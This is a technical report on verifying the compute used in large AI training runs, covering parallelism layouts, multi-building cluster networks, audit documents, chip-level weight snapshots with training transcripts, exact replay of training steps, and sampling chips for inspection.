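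Tensor parallelism splits individual tables of weights across chips. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta used the eight chips of a server. Each chip calculates only part of a layer's result, and the chips have to exchange these parts before they can continue. Because the model has 126 layers, they do this hundreds of times for every group of examples. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chips often have no other calculation to do during the exchange. Operators therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain.

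Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following ones, and so on. Each group sends its results forward to the next and later receives gradients back from it. For a passage of 8,192 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, the results at each boundary are about 134 million numbers, or 270 megabytes at 16 bits each. This traffic runs only between neighbouring groups, and the scale-out network can carry it. At the start of a step, the later groups wait for the first results to reach them. At the end, they are idle again while the earlier groups finish the backward pass. In DeepSeek-V3's training, this waiting took about 2 seconds of a 20-second step.

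Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing its experts, which are blocks of weights, on different chips. For each token, the software sends data to the chips that hold the chosen experts and collects the results. The choice changes from token to token, so any chip in the group may have to send data to any other. This all-to-all communication works best inside a scale-up domain, but a model with many experts may need several servers.

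Large runs combine these methods. In the main stage of Llama 3.1 405B's training, Meta used 8-way tensor parallelism and 16-way pipeline parallelism, so one copy of the model took up 128 chips in 16 servers. Data parallelism across 128 copies brought the total to 16,384 chips. For the final stage with very long passages, Meta also split each passage across 16 groups of chips (context parallelism). One copy then took up 2,048 chips, so the same total held only eight copies. This changed the traffic between chips considerably, even though the hardware could stay the same.

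### Combining the gradients

An all-reduce adds up the gradients from all the copies of the model and gives every copy the total. It runs between chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies. In Llama's main stage, the chips did this in 128 separate groups of 128.

A common method arranges the chips in a group in a ring. In a ring of four, each chip has a list of gradients cut into parts A, B, C and D. In the first round, chip 1 sends its part A to chip 2, chip 2 sends B to chip 3, chip 3 sends C to chip 4 and chip 4 sends D to chip 1. Each chip adds the part it receives to its own version and passes the sum on in the next round. After three rounds, part A has passed through all four chips and chip 4 has its complete total. Each of the other chips has the total of a different part. In three more rounds, the chips pass these totals around the ring until every chip has all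 four.

For *N* chips this takes 2(*N* − 1) rounds, and each chip sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of its gradient list. That factor is 1.5 with four chips and 1.875 with 16. It never reaches 2, so adding more copies of the model hardly increases how much each chip sends in a step.

The two halves can also run separately. For Llama 3, Meta's chips added up the gradients as in the first half, but each chip then kept only its own share of the totals and updated the corresponding weights. The chips later collected the new weights from each other. Some switches can do part of the adding, which reduces the traffic from each chip. An auditor comparing measured traffic with a declared run therefore has to know which method the operator used.

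### DeepSeek's eight networks

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the cluster of 2,048 H800 accelerators on which DeepSeek trained V3. Each of its 256 servers had eight accelerators and eight network cards for traffic between accelerators. The eight cards in a server each connected to a different scale-out network, or plane, with its own switches, though data could also cross between planes inside the server. The first accelerator in every server was on the first plane, the second on the second plane, and so on. An inspector who followed the cables of only one plane would therefore find 256 accelerators and could conclude that the cluster was an eighth of its actual size.

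This arrangement let DeepSeek use two layers of switches instead of three, which is cheaper. The design supports up to 16,384 accelerators, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of what the paper calls policy and regulatory constraints. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model on a conventional single network with the same chips, and it processed 272.5 billion tokens per day, almost the same as the 272.8 billion with eight planes. The speed of a run therefore doesn't show how the operator wired the cluster.

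The H800's NVLink connection has less than half the speed of the H100's, so DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. It also changed how the model chose experts. Each token used eight of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens shared. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the 256 experts are spread over eight servers, so a token's data might have to go to all eight. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crossed the scale-out network once for each server, and NVLink then passed it to the right accelerators inside. In practice, NVLink carried about 160 gigabytes per second each way and a network card about 40.

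Because slow links make some forms of parallelism inefficient, an auditor can compare the operator's declared parallelism with the wiring. If an operator claimed to have run tensor parallelism across many servers over slow links and still reached a normal model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the auditor would have good reason to ask for a demonstration.

### Clusters in several buildings

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs more than one building. Si and colleagues describe how Meta joined several nearby buildings into one network for its Llama 4 models. Each building has several zones, with switches at the rack, zone and building levels. The top switches in each building link directly to those in every other building. Oversubscription is 2.8 to 1 both between zones and between buildings, much lower than in the Llama 3 cluster.

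The delay still increases with distance. Compared with the delay within a rack, it is 7 times as long between two racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta arranged its training around these delays. Meta keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building and sends only the combined gradients between buildings. It uses 10 to 20 copies, so each takes up several thousand accelerators.

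Separate copies also reduce the training time lost to failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole job stops and takes 10 minutes to restart each time, it trains only 44% of the time. Under Meta's new method, only the affected copy restarts while the others continue. In a test with 98,000 accelerators, this cut the interruption to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Meta ran this test only once because of its cost, and checked the effect on model quality on only 256 accelerators.

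When a copy of the model comes back after a failure, it loads the current weights from a healthy copy while the others train on the next batch. At the end of that step, the returning copy joins the all-reduce with gradients of zero, receives the same total as the others and makes the same update. Its thousands of accelerators therefore appear in that step's gradient exchange although they didn't train on any data during the step.

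Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of the link needed for a run across two distant sites, although its own buildings are close together. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion weights. At two bytes per gradient, the gradients of one copy come to 4 terabytes. If each site first added up its own copies' gradients, it would send about 4 terabytes to the other site in every step. A step takes about 20 seconds at Meta, so the link would need to carry 1.6 Tb/s in each direction, or four connections of 400 Gb/s. The distance would add little delay, because light covers 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

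NVIDIA recommends at least two 100 Gb/s links for the ordinary outside connection of a GB200 cluster. The same exchange would take 160 seconds over two such links, eight times as long as the step. A small outside connection therefore makes a run across both sites less likely, but doesn't rule it out, because the operator could exchange gradients less often or compress them.

### Storage, management and outside connections

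Besides the networks that carry gradients, servers need others, including a storage network that brings in training data and takes away checkpoints, the saved weights from which a run can restart. Meta's storage for Llama 3 was spread over 7,500 servers and could handle 2 TB/s continuously, with peaks of 7 TB/s that were useful because all the chips save their weights at about the same time. Storage networks are often oversubscribed too. The ratio for the servers is 5 to 3 in NVIDIA's GB200 plan and about 4 to 3 for the later B300, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*.

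Management traffic is either in-band or out-of-band. The in-band network lets users log in, start jobs and download software. The out-of-band network connects to small control processors that work even when the server is off. It is slow, but it reaches the trays, switches, storage systems and power strips, so an auditor can use it to compare the devices that respond with the operator's inventory. That reach also makes it dangerous if an attacker gets in, and *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) recommends protecting it at the highest level.

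These networks don't always have their own cables. NVIDIA's GB200 plan has five networks on four physical systems, because storage and in-band management share the same Ethernet switches. DeepSeek gave each server a separate card for storage. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) notes that there is no standard layout, and that some sites merge networks that others keep apart. Separate cables make an auditor's work easier because a cable's position then shows what kind of traffic it should carry. Links of up to about 3 to 5 metres inside a rack are usually copper, and longer ones are optical fibre, which is easier to monitor.

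A separate network can carry unexpected data. When one of Meta's model copies restarts after a failure, its servers fetch the weights from healthy servers over an ordinary web protocol, which leaves the fast accelerator network free for training. An auditor who looked for weights only on the storage and accelerator networks would miss this transfer.

Engineers also divide traffic by direction. North-south traffic usually means traffic between the data centre and the outside world, and east-west traffic means traffic that stays inside. But NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a plan for cloud providers, uses "North/South" as another name for the network that connects the different parts of the data centre. Storage systems are the main users of that network, and much of its traffic never leaves the building. An auditor who asks for records of north-south traffic should therefore specify the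 links that cross the boundary of the site.

Nacicankaya describes these as a few fibres at the edge of the building, all of which an inspector could monitor. That description fits a cluster in a single building. In Meta's design, the accelerator network itself extends into the neighbouring buildings, so the auditor must either treat all the buildings as one site or inspect the links between them as well.

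### Renting chips from a cloud

NVIDIA's plan for cloud providers allows for up to 64 pods, or about 74,000 accelerators, which many customers can share. A customer usually rents virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but which software creates on the provider's servers. According to Google Cloud, each Ironwood virtual machine has four chips and takes up a whole server, so no other customer can use those chips at the same time. But a virtual machine's name doesn't permanently identify a piece of hardware. If a server breaks, the provider can restart the virtual machine on another, and the customer may not notice that the chips have changed.

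Customers may also share switches and cables. Providers separate each customer's traffic in software, for example with VXLAN, which labels data so that several virtual networks can run over the same cables. NVIDIA uses it in the GB200 plan to separate storage from management traffic. A cable map alone therefore won't show which chips can exchange data, because two chips on the same switch may be unable to do so, while two at opposite ends of the building may belong to the same job.

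Failures also change which chips a training run uses. NVIDIA's management software moves jobs from faulty servers to healthy ones. In Meta's simplest method, the job returns all its accelerators to the company's private cloud after a failure and requests a new set, which can take up to five minutes. Meta can shorten this delay by keeping spare accelerators ready.

As a result, the chips a developer rents, the chips the scheduler assigns to the job and the chips that do the training are three different sets. Suppose the developer in the opening example rented 21,000 accelerators, assigned 20,000 to the run and kept 1,000 as spares. If it trained 16 copies of the model with Meta's method and one copy failed, 18,750 accelerators would continue training while the other 1,250 restarted. The provider's bill would show 21,000 accelerators, the scheduler 20,000 and the training software's log 18,750.

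The serial numbers on the lists would also change over three months. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 accelerators. At this rate, 20,000 accelerators in servers of eight would have about 530 interruptions in 92 days. Many servers would work again after a restart, but others would need replacing. An inspector who arrived in May with the list from March would probably find many differences, even if the developer had been honest.

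### Layout documents an auditor should request

An auditor can reconstruct most of this from five documents, if the operator has kept the older versions. All five come from the operator or its cloud provider, so they are evidence only to the extent that an inspector has checked them against the building.

| Document | What it proves once checked | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rack plan with serial numbers | How many chips of each type the site has, and where they are | Whether the chips were in use |
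| Cable map | Which chips could exchange data, and at what speed | Whether the operator allowed them to |
| Switch configuration and its change log | Which chips could communicate on a given day | Whether they did |
| Job-to-chip assignment history | Which chips the scheduler gave to each job, hour by hour | What the job really computed |
| List of links to other sites | How much data could leave or enter each second | Whether another site took part in the run |

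An inspector can find errors in the first two documents by comparing them. A GB200 cluster built to NVIDIA's plan has four leaf switches per rack, so 100 racks should have 400. The operator might have 416, because NVIDIA advises customers to install switches for a full unit of eight racks even if some of the racks are missing. But if the cable map shows 512 leaf switches, the other 96 are unexplained, and they are enough for 24 more racks with 1,728 accelerators. The operator may be planning to expand, but the inspector should check where the cables from those switches end.

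For a Google pod, the switch configuration has to include the light paths through the optical switches. A copy made during the inspection shows only how the racks are connected that day, so the auditor needs a dated record of changes for the whole run. The auditor can check a few of these changes against the assignment history. For example, if the scheduler gave a 4,096-chip slice to one job, the optical switches should have joined 64 cubes at the same time.

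The assignment history is more useful if the operator adds a map of which part of the model each chip held. Large operators need such a map for their own repairs. Meta used its map to find a faulty server when 32 of a model's 2 trillion weights suddenly took on extreme values. With this map, an auditor could choose a chip at random and know which part of the declared model should be on it. Meta's fault-finding tool also reads more detailed data from every accelerator every 5 to 20 seconds, but the servers hold these data only temporarily in memory. An auditor who wants them has to agree with the operator before the run on what to keep.

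The list of outside links should cover every fibre that leaves the building, including private connections to neighbouring buildings and fibres the operator describes as unused. It should give the capacity of each fibre and name the equipment at both ends. The auditor can then compare the list with the cables that pass through the walls. If a fibre leads to a building the operator hasn't declared, the auditor has to find out what is there before accepting any upper limit on the run's compute.

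## Why one chip's record does not describe a whole run

The layout documents show which chips could have worked together and which job the scheduler assigned them to. To find out what the chips computed, an auditor needs evidence from inside the run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed collecting this evidence on the chips themselves. He wanted to catch any large training run that breaks agreed rules. A record from one chip can be enough for that, but measuring how much compute a run used requires much more evidence.

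### Snapshots and transcripts

The scheme relies on the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip's work and sends a copy of the weight shard, the part of the model's weights in that chip's memory, to the server's host processor. The operator stores the copy. The firmware also calculates a hash of the shard, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the shard changes. It either saves the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second version, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt.

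The snapshot times have to be random because an operator that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, a chip in the opening example would have about nine hashes after 92 days.

Later, an inspector reads the hashes from a sample of chips. For each hash, the operator produces the stored shard, and the verifier recalculates the hash to confirm that it matches. The operator must then provide a training transcript that explains the shard. The transcript contains the run's settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order the model saw them, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier checks that training with these settings and data would have produced the shard. If so, the transcript shows what data the model was trained on and how much arithmetic the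 training had taken by that point.

The check works because the settings and data almost completely determine a shard's millions or billions of values. An operator that wants to pass off a forbidden run as a legal one has to invent a different training history that produces the same values.

The firmware also has to find the weights in memory, and different training programs put them in different places. Shavit suggests logging the compiled program along with the shard, or having a trusted server approve the program before it runs. Detecting a training job is harder, because the same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish the two. Until someone finds one, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and his guarantee would cover only the chips the operator lets the verifier monitor.

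Even if each chip takes a snapshot only once every ten days, a cluster of 20,000 chips takes 2,000 a day, or one every 43 seconds. The chips in a run wait for each other, so if each snapshot held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose about 2% of its time. Shavit recommends taking as few snapshots as the detection method allows.

### How little of the model one chip holds

During training, the chips store more than the weights. In a common set-up, each weight takes up about 16 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit weight used in the calculations, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam, a widely used update method, keeps for every weight. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives:

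*405 billion weights × 16 bytes ≈ 6.5 TB*

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least 81 H100s, not counting the memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass. If Meta had spread the 6.5 TB evenly over its 16,384 chips, each would have held about 0.4 GB, which is the data for 25 million weights, or 0.006% of the model.

Meta's real layout was less even. One copy of the model took up 128 chips, so each chip needed about 3.2 billion of the 16-bit weights, or 6.3 GB. The 127 chips in the same position in the other copies needed the same weights. The copies divided the work of updating them, so each chip kept the precise values and running averages for only about 25 million. Depending on which region of memory the firmware reads, a snapshot could therefore contain 3.2 billion weights that many other chips also hold, or 25 million precise values that no other chip holds.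 The auditor and the operator have to agree on the region before the run. They also have to decide what to do if a freeze happens during a weight update, because the shard then mixes values from two steps.

### What the auditor can't read from a shard

If the transcript is authentic, a matching shard is strong evidence that the chip took part in that run, and it shows which part of the model the chip held and at which step. This may be enough for Shavit's purpose, because a single snapshot from late in a forbidden run exposes the whole run.

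Without a transcript, a verifier who finds one shard of a model doesn't know what the other shards contain or how many there are. A shard of 3.2 billion weights could be one of 128 in a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or one of eight in a model with 25 billion weights. Shavit wants operators to keep a transcript for every run found on a sampled chip, however small the run, because the verifier can't determine a run's size from one shard.

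The auditor also cannot work out the number of copies of the model, because they all have the same weights after each update. Meta trained Llama with 128 copies, using each chip for about 78 days. A single copy on 128 chips, processing the same batches one after another, would have taken 27 years but reached the same weights apart from small rounding differences.

An auditor can't infer the compute from the amount of memory in use either. The mixture-of-experts model Trinity Large needs about 6.4 TB of training state, almost as much as Llama, but uses about a thirtieth of the arithmetic per token.

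Finally, a snapshot doesn't show what happened after it was taken. An early snapshot from a run that later exceeds a legal limit looks the same as one from a run that stopped in time. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, and suggests that a verifier who needs an earlier warning set a lower limit.

### From one shard to the run

To relate one chip's shard to the whole run, the auditor needs the parallelism layout, a list of the participating chips, and timestamps that the operator can't alter.

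The layout assigns each chip a part of the model. If an inspector picks a chip that should have held layers 49 to 56, and its snapshot matches another part of the model, then either the layout or the transcript is wrong. Checking enough random positions makes it hard for an operator to list chips as part of the run when they were training something else.

An auditor can use the timestamps to measure the pace of the run. Suppose a model like Llama, with 405 billion weights, trains on 16 million tokens per step. A snapshot from noon on 10 April matches step 400,000, and one from another chip at noon on 11 April matches step 414,400, so the run averaged one step every 6 seconds. At six FLOP per weight per token, this is 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 395 TFLOP/s for each of 16,384 chips. On an H100 that is an MFU of 40%, which is normal. If the operator had listed only 8,192 chips, each would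 have needed an MFU of 80%, and the auditor would have good reason to look for unlisted chips.

This gives the hardware formula the missing independent utilisation figure. The developer can't simply halve the declared number of tokens, because repeating the sampled parts of the run with half the tokens would give different weights. The method depends on reliable clocks. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working paper about hashes from a different source, devices that monitor network links. In its design, the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives, so neither has to trust the other's clock. Shavit's trusted server could do the same. Hashes that stay on the chip until an inspection would need some other proof of when the firmware made them.

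An operator can also disguise a long run by declaring it as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short, recorded seed. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning normally start from a trained model, so the rule would need an exception for these stages, requiring the operator to name the parent model and add its compute to the total.

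Shavit's paper doesn't explain how to confirm the layout. He raises the question in a footnote about chips for education and small-scale research, which a verifier might exempt if their wiring made large runs impossible. He writes that checking afterwards how a data centre had connected its chips is "beyond the scope of this work". The switch settings and assignment history from the previous section are the obvious evidence, but the operator supplies them.

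### Repeating part of the training

To test a transcript, the verifier loads a recorded checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches up to the next checkpoint, and checks whether the results match. A few steps from a recorded starting point are repeatable, apart from small numerical differences. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Starting from new random weights would not work either because, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, runs that start from different random weights end in different, equally valid models. To test a snapshot, the verifier starts from the last checkpoint before it and trains up to the step at which the chip froze.

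The starting checkpoint must contain more than weights. The system in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) saves the weights being trained, Adam's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of each update), the step counters and the position in the training data. If any of these is missing, the repeated run can differ from the original. A verifier can therefore compare results against Shavit's snapshot of one weight shard, but can't restart training from it.

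The verifier also needs enough chips for a complete copy of the model. The forward and backward passes go through every layer, so one chip can't repeat its own part of a step without data from the others. For Llama 3.1 405B, this means at least the 81 chips from the memory calculation, or 128 with Meta's layout. A step that took 6 seconds on 16,384 chips would take about 13 minutes on 128, because one copy of the model would have to do the work of 128 copies. Repeating 100 steps would take about 21 hours.

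However, saving checkpoints more often takes up more of the operator's storage space. A checkpoint can leave out the gradients and the 16-bit weights, which the software can recalculate, so it takes 12 bytes per weight, or 4.9 TB for Llama. At 16 million tokens per step, the full run would take nearly a million steps, and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would require nearly 50 petabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would cut this to 5 petabytes, but the verifier would need nine days on 128 chips to recompute the steps between one checkpoint and the next.

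A verifier can use fewer chips by keeping most of the model in slower memory and loading a few layers at a time, though this takes longer. The verifier can also repeat the computation for only a block of layers, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does for fine-tuning, but the operator must then also commit to the values that pass in and out of the block, which adds record-keeping during the run.

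### Why the last digits change

Even an honest run may not repeat exactly. Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which they add numbers matters. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4, for a total of 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. Training involves enormous numbers of such sums, and each step starts from the results of the last one, so small differences can grow.

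Different chip types split long sums among their arithmetic units in different ways. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other differences between chips. Some hardware rounds once after multiplying and adding, while other hardware rounds after each operation. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different numbers on different types of processor. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its matrix units round and add, so *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reproduce those units' results on an ordinary processor.

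The layout of the chips also changes the order in which numbers are added. With tensor parallelism across eight chips, each chip adds up an eighth of a sum before the chips combine the parts, whereas with four chips each adds up a quarter. When an all-reduce combines gradients from several copies of the model, the order depends on the number of copies and how the software arranges them. A verifier who repeats the work of 128 copies on one copy must therefore add up their gradients in the original order to get the same last digits.

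Shavit put the differences down to hardware noise, which would make them unavoidable. Later tests suggest that most of them have causes an operator can record. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes tests of finished models in dozens of set-ups. Nearly all gave results identical to the last bit when the settings stayed the same, and changing the set-up changed the results in a consistent way. For an exact repeat, Cankaya says, an operator would have to record the chip model, the exact weights, the parallelism layout, the software versions and the number of examples the chip processes together. He is mainly discussing inference, where he says only the number of examples changes from moment to moment. In a long training run, hardware failures can change the layout as well.

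If the verifier can't repeat the work exactly, it has to accept results that are close enough, and a cheating operator can hide small changes within that tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* found that errors in repeated fine-tuning stayed small but grew with the number of layers and steps in the block. In its inference tests with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the errors were large enough for an attacker to exploit the tolerance.

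Making a run exactly repeatable removes this leeway but slows training. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for its training software, distinguishes between following the same course from the same seed, which has little effect on performance, and matching every bit, which involves performance trade-offs. A developer also has to choose bit-for-bit matching before the run starts.

### From Proof-of-Learning to exact replay

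Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2021 as Proof-of-Learning, so that a developer could prove it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own. The developer keeps its checkpoints and data order, and the verifier repeats selected segments of the training, prioritizing those where the weights changed most. The verifier accepts a segment if the distance between the recorded and repeated weights is below a set tolerance. Other researchers later found ways to pass the test with false records.

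An auditor faces a stronger opponent than Proof-of-Learning assumes. The false claimant in that scheme has only the finished model and the unordered data, while an operator has the true history and can alter it. Shavit also assumes that a determined operator might spend more compute on the forgery than on the original run. His stricter version, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, therefore requires that verification finish within a fixed time and that any successful forgery take at least a certain, preferably enormous, amount of time. He leaves open how to design a protocol that provably meets both requirements.

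Shavit also suggests requiring the operator to commit to its settings and data by logging their hash on the chip before training starts. The operator doesn't yet know which weights the run will produce or when the firmware will take a snapshot, so it can't prepare a false transcript that leads to the right shard.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed this idea in 2023 as Proof-of-Training-Data. In their protocol, the developer commits to a random seed that fixes the data order. The protocol also relies on a model's tendency to temporarily fit recent examples unusually well. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect on the data the developer says were just used, the developer's claim is probably false. The test needs only forward passes, so it uses far less compute than repeating the training.

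In what Baker and colleagues call "glue-ing", an operator presents pieces of different runs as one continuous run. Only the segments containing the joins are false. If a transcript has 10,000 segments and one join, an auditor who repeats 100 random segments has a 1% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment. They also propose rules for the transcript as a whole, such as requiring the checkpoints to improve with additional compute at roughly the rate known from other models.

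More recent work has focused on removing the numerical differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes training at higher precision than the final result needs and rounding after each intermediate calculation, so that small differences between chips usually disappear. When a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. This method produced identical training on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

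Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, fixed the order of addition in every sum for a complete pretraining run on a cluster. Anyone can repeat a single step on one machine, including an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and confirm that every bit matches. The company published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and wants many volunteers to check the whole run between them. The model has 1.61 billion weights, so its training state would be about 26 GB at 16 bytes per weight, small enough for one machine. Llama 3.1 405B has about 250 times as many weights, so its training state would be about 6.5 TB.

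Xia and colleagues tested an audit of fine-tuning for a customer who doesn't trust the company doing the work. The company commits to a record of every step before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which keeps the checkpoints small. In their experiments, 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. But a matching step shows only that the company calculated that step correctly from the weights it started with, so steps that follow a tampered one can still match. If the auditor checks ten random steps in a run of 200, the chance of choosing at least one false step is 5% if there is one and 41% if there are ten.

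An auditor can try to improve these odds by first checking steps where the error or the weights changed unusually. In two tests with altered learning rates, this cut audit time by 49% and 67%. But only one of 15 skipped updates looked unusual, and the audit for those took 38% longer than with random checks. The company being audited also supplies the readings, so it could smooth them to avoid attention.

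| Work | What the researchers repeated or checked | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning (2021) | Segments of training | Small image classifiers |
| Proof-of-Training-Data (2023) | Whether checkpoints fit the declared data | Mainly GPT-2, 124 million weights |
| *Optimistic Verifiable Training* (2024) | Training on three GPU types, exactly | GPT-2, 117 million weights |
| Donaghy and colleagues (2026) | Steps of pretraining, exactly | 1.61 billion weights |
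| Xia and colleagues (2026) | Steps of LoRA fine-tuning, exactly | 14 billion weights |

The hardware company Amodo Design is preparing a pilot of such checks on one rack of NVIDIA H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). The pilot combines network monitoring with *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking a finished model's outputs when the repeated calculation doesn't match exactly. It should show how recomputation works on real equipment, but inference is easier to check than training. A verifier can repeat one response from fixed weights, without a checkpoint of the training state or gradients from thousands of other chips.

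### Expert layers

In a mixture-of-experts model, a chip may hold only a few experts, whose weights depend mainly on the tokens that the model sent to them. To repeat a step, the verifier has to send each token to the same experts as before. DeepSeek-V3 scores 256 experts for each token and uses the eight with the highest scores. If the eighth and ninth scores are almost the same, a rounding difference in the last digit can change which expert is chosen. The token then goes through different weights, which makes the difference in the results much larger.

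The operator could record which experts the model chose, and the verifier could follow those choices instead of making its own. With 256 experts, each choice takes one byte. A model with 60 expert layers that chooses eight experts in each would need 480 bytes per token, or about 5 petabytes for 10 trillion tokens. That is as much as the less frequent set of Llama checkpoints. The verifier would still have to check that the recorded choices were plausible, for example by confirming that every expert used had a score at or very near the top eight. Otherwise, the operator could use false choices to steer the repeated step towards the weights it wanted.

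### Separate fleets for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often runs on two groups of chips. One generates attempts at tasks, and the other trains on the scored attempts and regularly sends the first group new weights. The generating chips don't need to store gradients or the optimizer's running averages. With 8-bit weights, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 GB and fits on one server with eight H100s, while training Llama 3.1 405B took 128 chips per copy.

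A snapshot from a chip that generates outputs for training may contain a much larger shard of the model than one from a chip that updates the weights, and in a different number format. Its hash will then match nothing in the training fleet. To link the two, the verifier has to convert the training chips' weights exactly as the operator converted them for generation. The snapshot also looks like one from a server that answers users' questions with the same model. An operator could therefore declare these chips as ordinary inference and, since generation can take more compute than the weight updates, considerably understate the run's total compute.

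The transcript is also harder to check. An operator can't commit to the training data before the run, because the model generates it during the run, and Shavit says it is not obvious how to extend his method to this case. The operator could instead commit to each batch of attempts after generating it but before training on it. The record would have to include which version of the weights produced each attempt, since the generating chips may be a few updates behind. It would also need the responses from any outside tools the model used, such as web search, because a search may give a different answer a month later.

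The whole process can be repeated exactly at small scale. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a documentation page for software that pairs a generating program with a training program, gives the settings for this and an example script for a model with 0.5 billion weights. One setting makes the all-reduce use a ring, so the chips always add the gradients in the same order.

### Chips replaced during the run

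Shavit's first version of the scheme stores hashes on the chip, so a chip that breaks and is replaced during a run still holds part of that run's record. The operator has to keep every replaced chip until an inspector has read it. The version that sends hashes to a trusted server avoids this. A repaired chip may return to a different job, so its log can contain shards from several models, and the auditor needs the chip's assignment history to tell which shards belong to which model.

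Replacing chips can also affect the calculation. If the operator restarts on fewer chips or a different type, the order of the sums may change from that step on. Donaghy and colleagues fix the order of the sums and designed their run to keep the data in the same order when the number of chips changes. A run without these precautions needs a dated record of every change. If the operator restarts failed copies separately, as Meta does in its largest clusters, the verifier must also know which copies contributed gradients to each step.

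Restarts can make an honest operator look dishonest. Suppose a chip takes a snapshot at step 5,060, the run fails at step 5,080, and training resumes from a checkpoint at step 5,000. When the run reaches step 5,060 again, the weights will differ in their last digits if the restart changed the order of the sums, and their hash won't match the snapshot's. The snapshot now comes from abandoned steps that aren't part of the final model's history. The run in the opening example would have about 530 interruptions, so this could happen often. To explain such hashes, the operator has to keep records of the abandoned steps as well as those that led to the final model.

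## How many chips have to be inspected

A large training run leaves snapshots on thousands of chips, and an auditor who finds any one snapshot can demand the transcript of the whole run. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, the auditor therefore only needs to inspect a random sample large enough to probably include a chip that took part. Shavit calculated the required sample size. Sampling is most useful for finding runs that the operator hid or described falsely, because the assignment history of an honestly declared run already lists its chips.

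### Inspecting one chip

The inspector picks a chip by its serial number, and the operator has to produce that chip. Manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, so the inspector can read it from the hardware as well as through software. A match shows that the operator has presented the right chip and hasn't secretly resold it. The inspector then copies the hashes of the weight snapshots from the chip's log to compare them with the operator's transcripts. Finally, the inspector checks for physical tampering with the parts that control logging, such as the mechanism that lets the chip run only approved firmware.

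A chip could also report its log remotely, and Shavit thinks this might deter most operators from cheating. But an operator has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and a skilled attacker with that access can defeat a chip's built-in protections. Most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the manufacturer uses tamper-evident packaging.

Inspectors can go to the data centre, which saves effort if it holds several of the chosen chips. Alternatively, the operator can remove the server's storage drives and send the rest of the server to a neutral site, so that no inspector has to enter the building. Removing one chip from a GB200 cluster takes the other three in its tray offline and interrupts any job running on them. Large jobs already have several interruptions a day, so a few dozen removals a month across a whole fleet would add little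 disruption.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice visits at random times, which make it harder to cover up a violation. It also suggests video surveillance in data centres, in storage and during transport to catch tampering directly. The auditor needs a strict rule for chips that the operator can't present for inspection. If the sample has only 12 chips and the operator is allowed to excuse one as lost, it could withhold the only chip with evidence against it. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

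### The sample size formula

Suppose the auditor wants to catch a run of *H* operations that lasts *T* days. If each chip does at most *a* operations per day, the run needs at least *H* ÷ (*aT*) chips. If the operator owns *C* chips and the auditor picks one at random, the chance that it took part is at least *H* ÷ (*aTC*).

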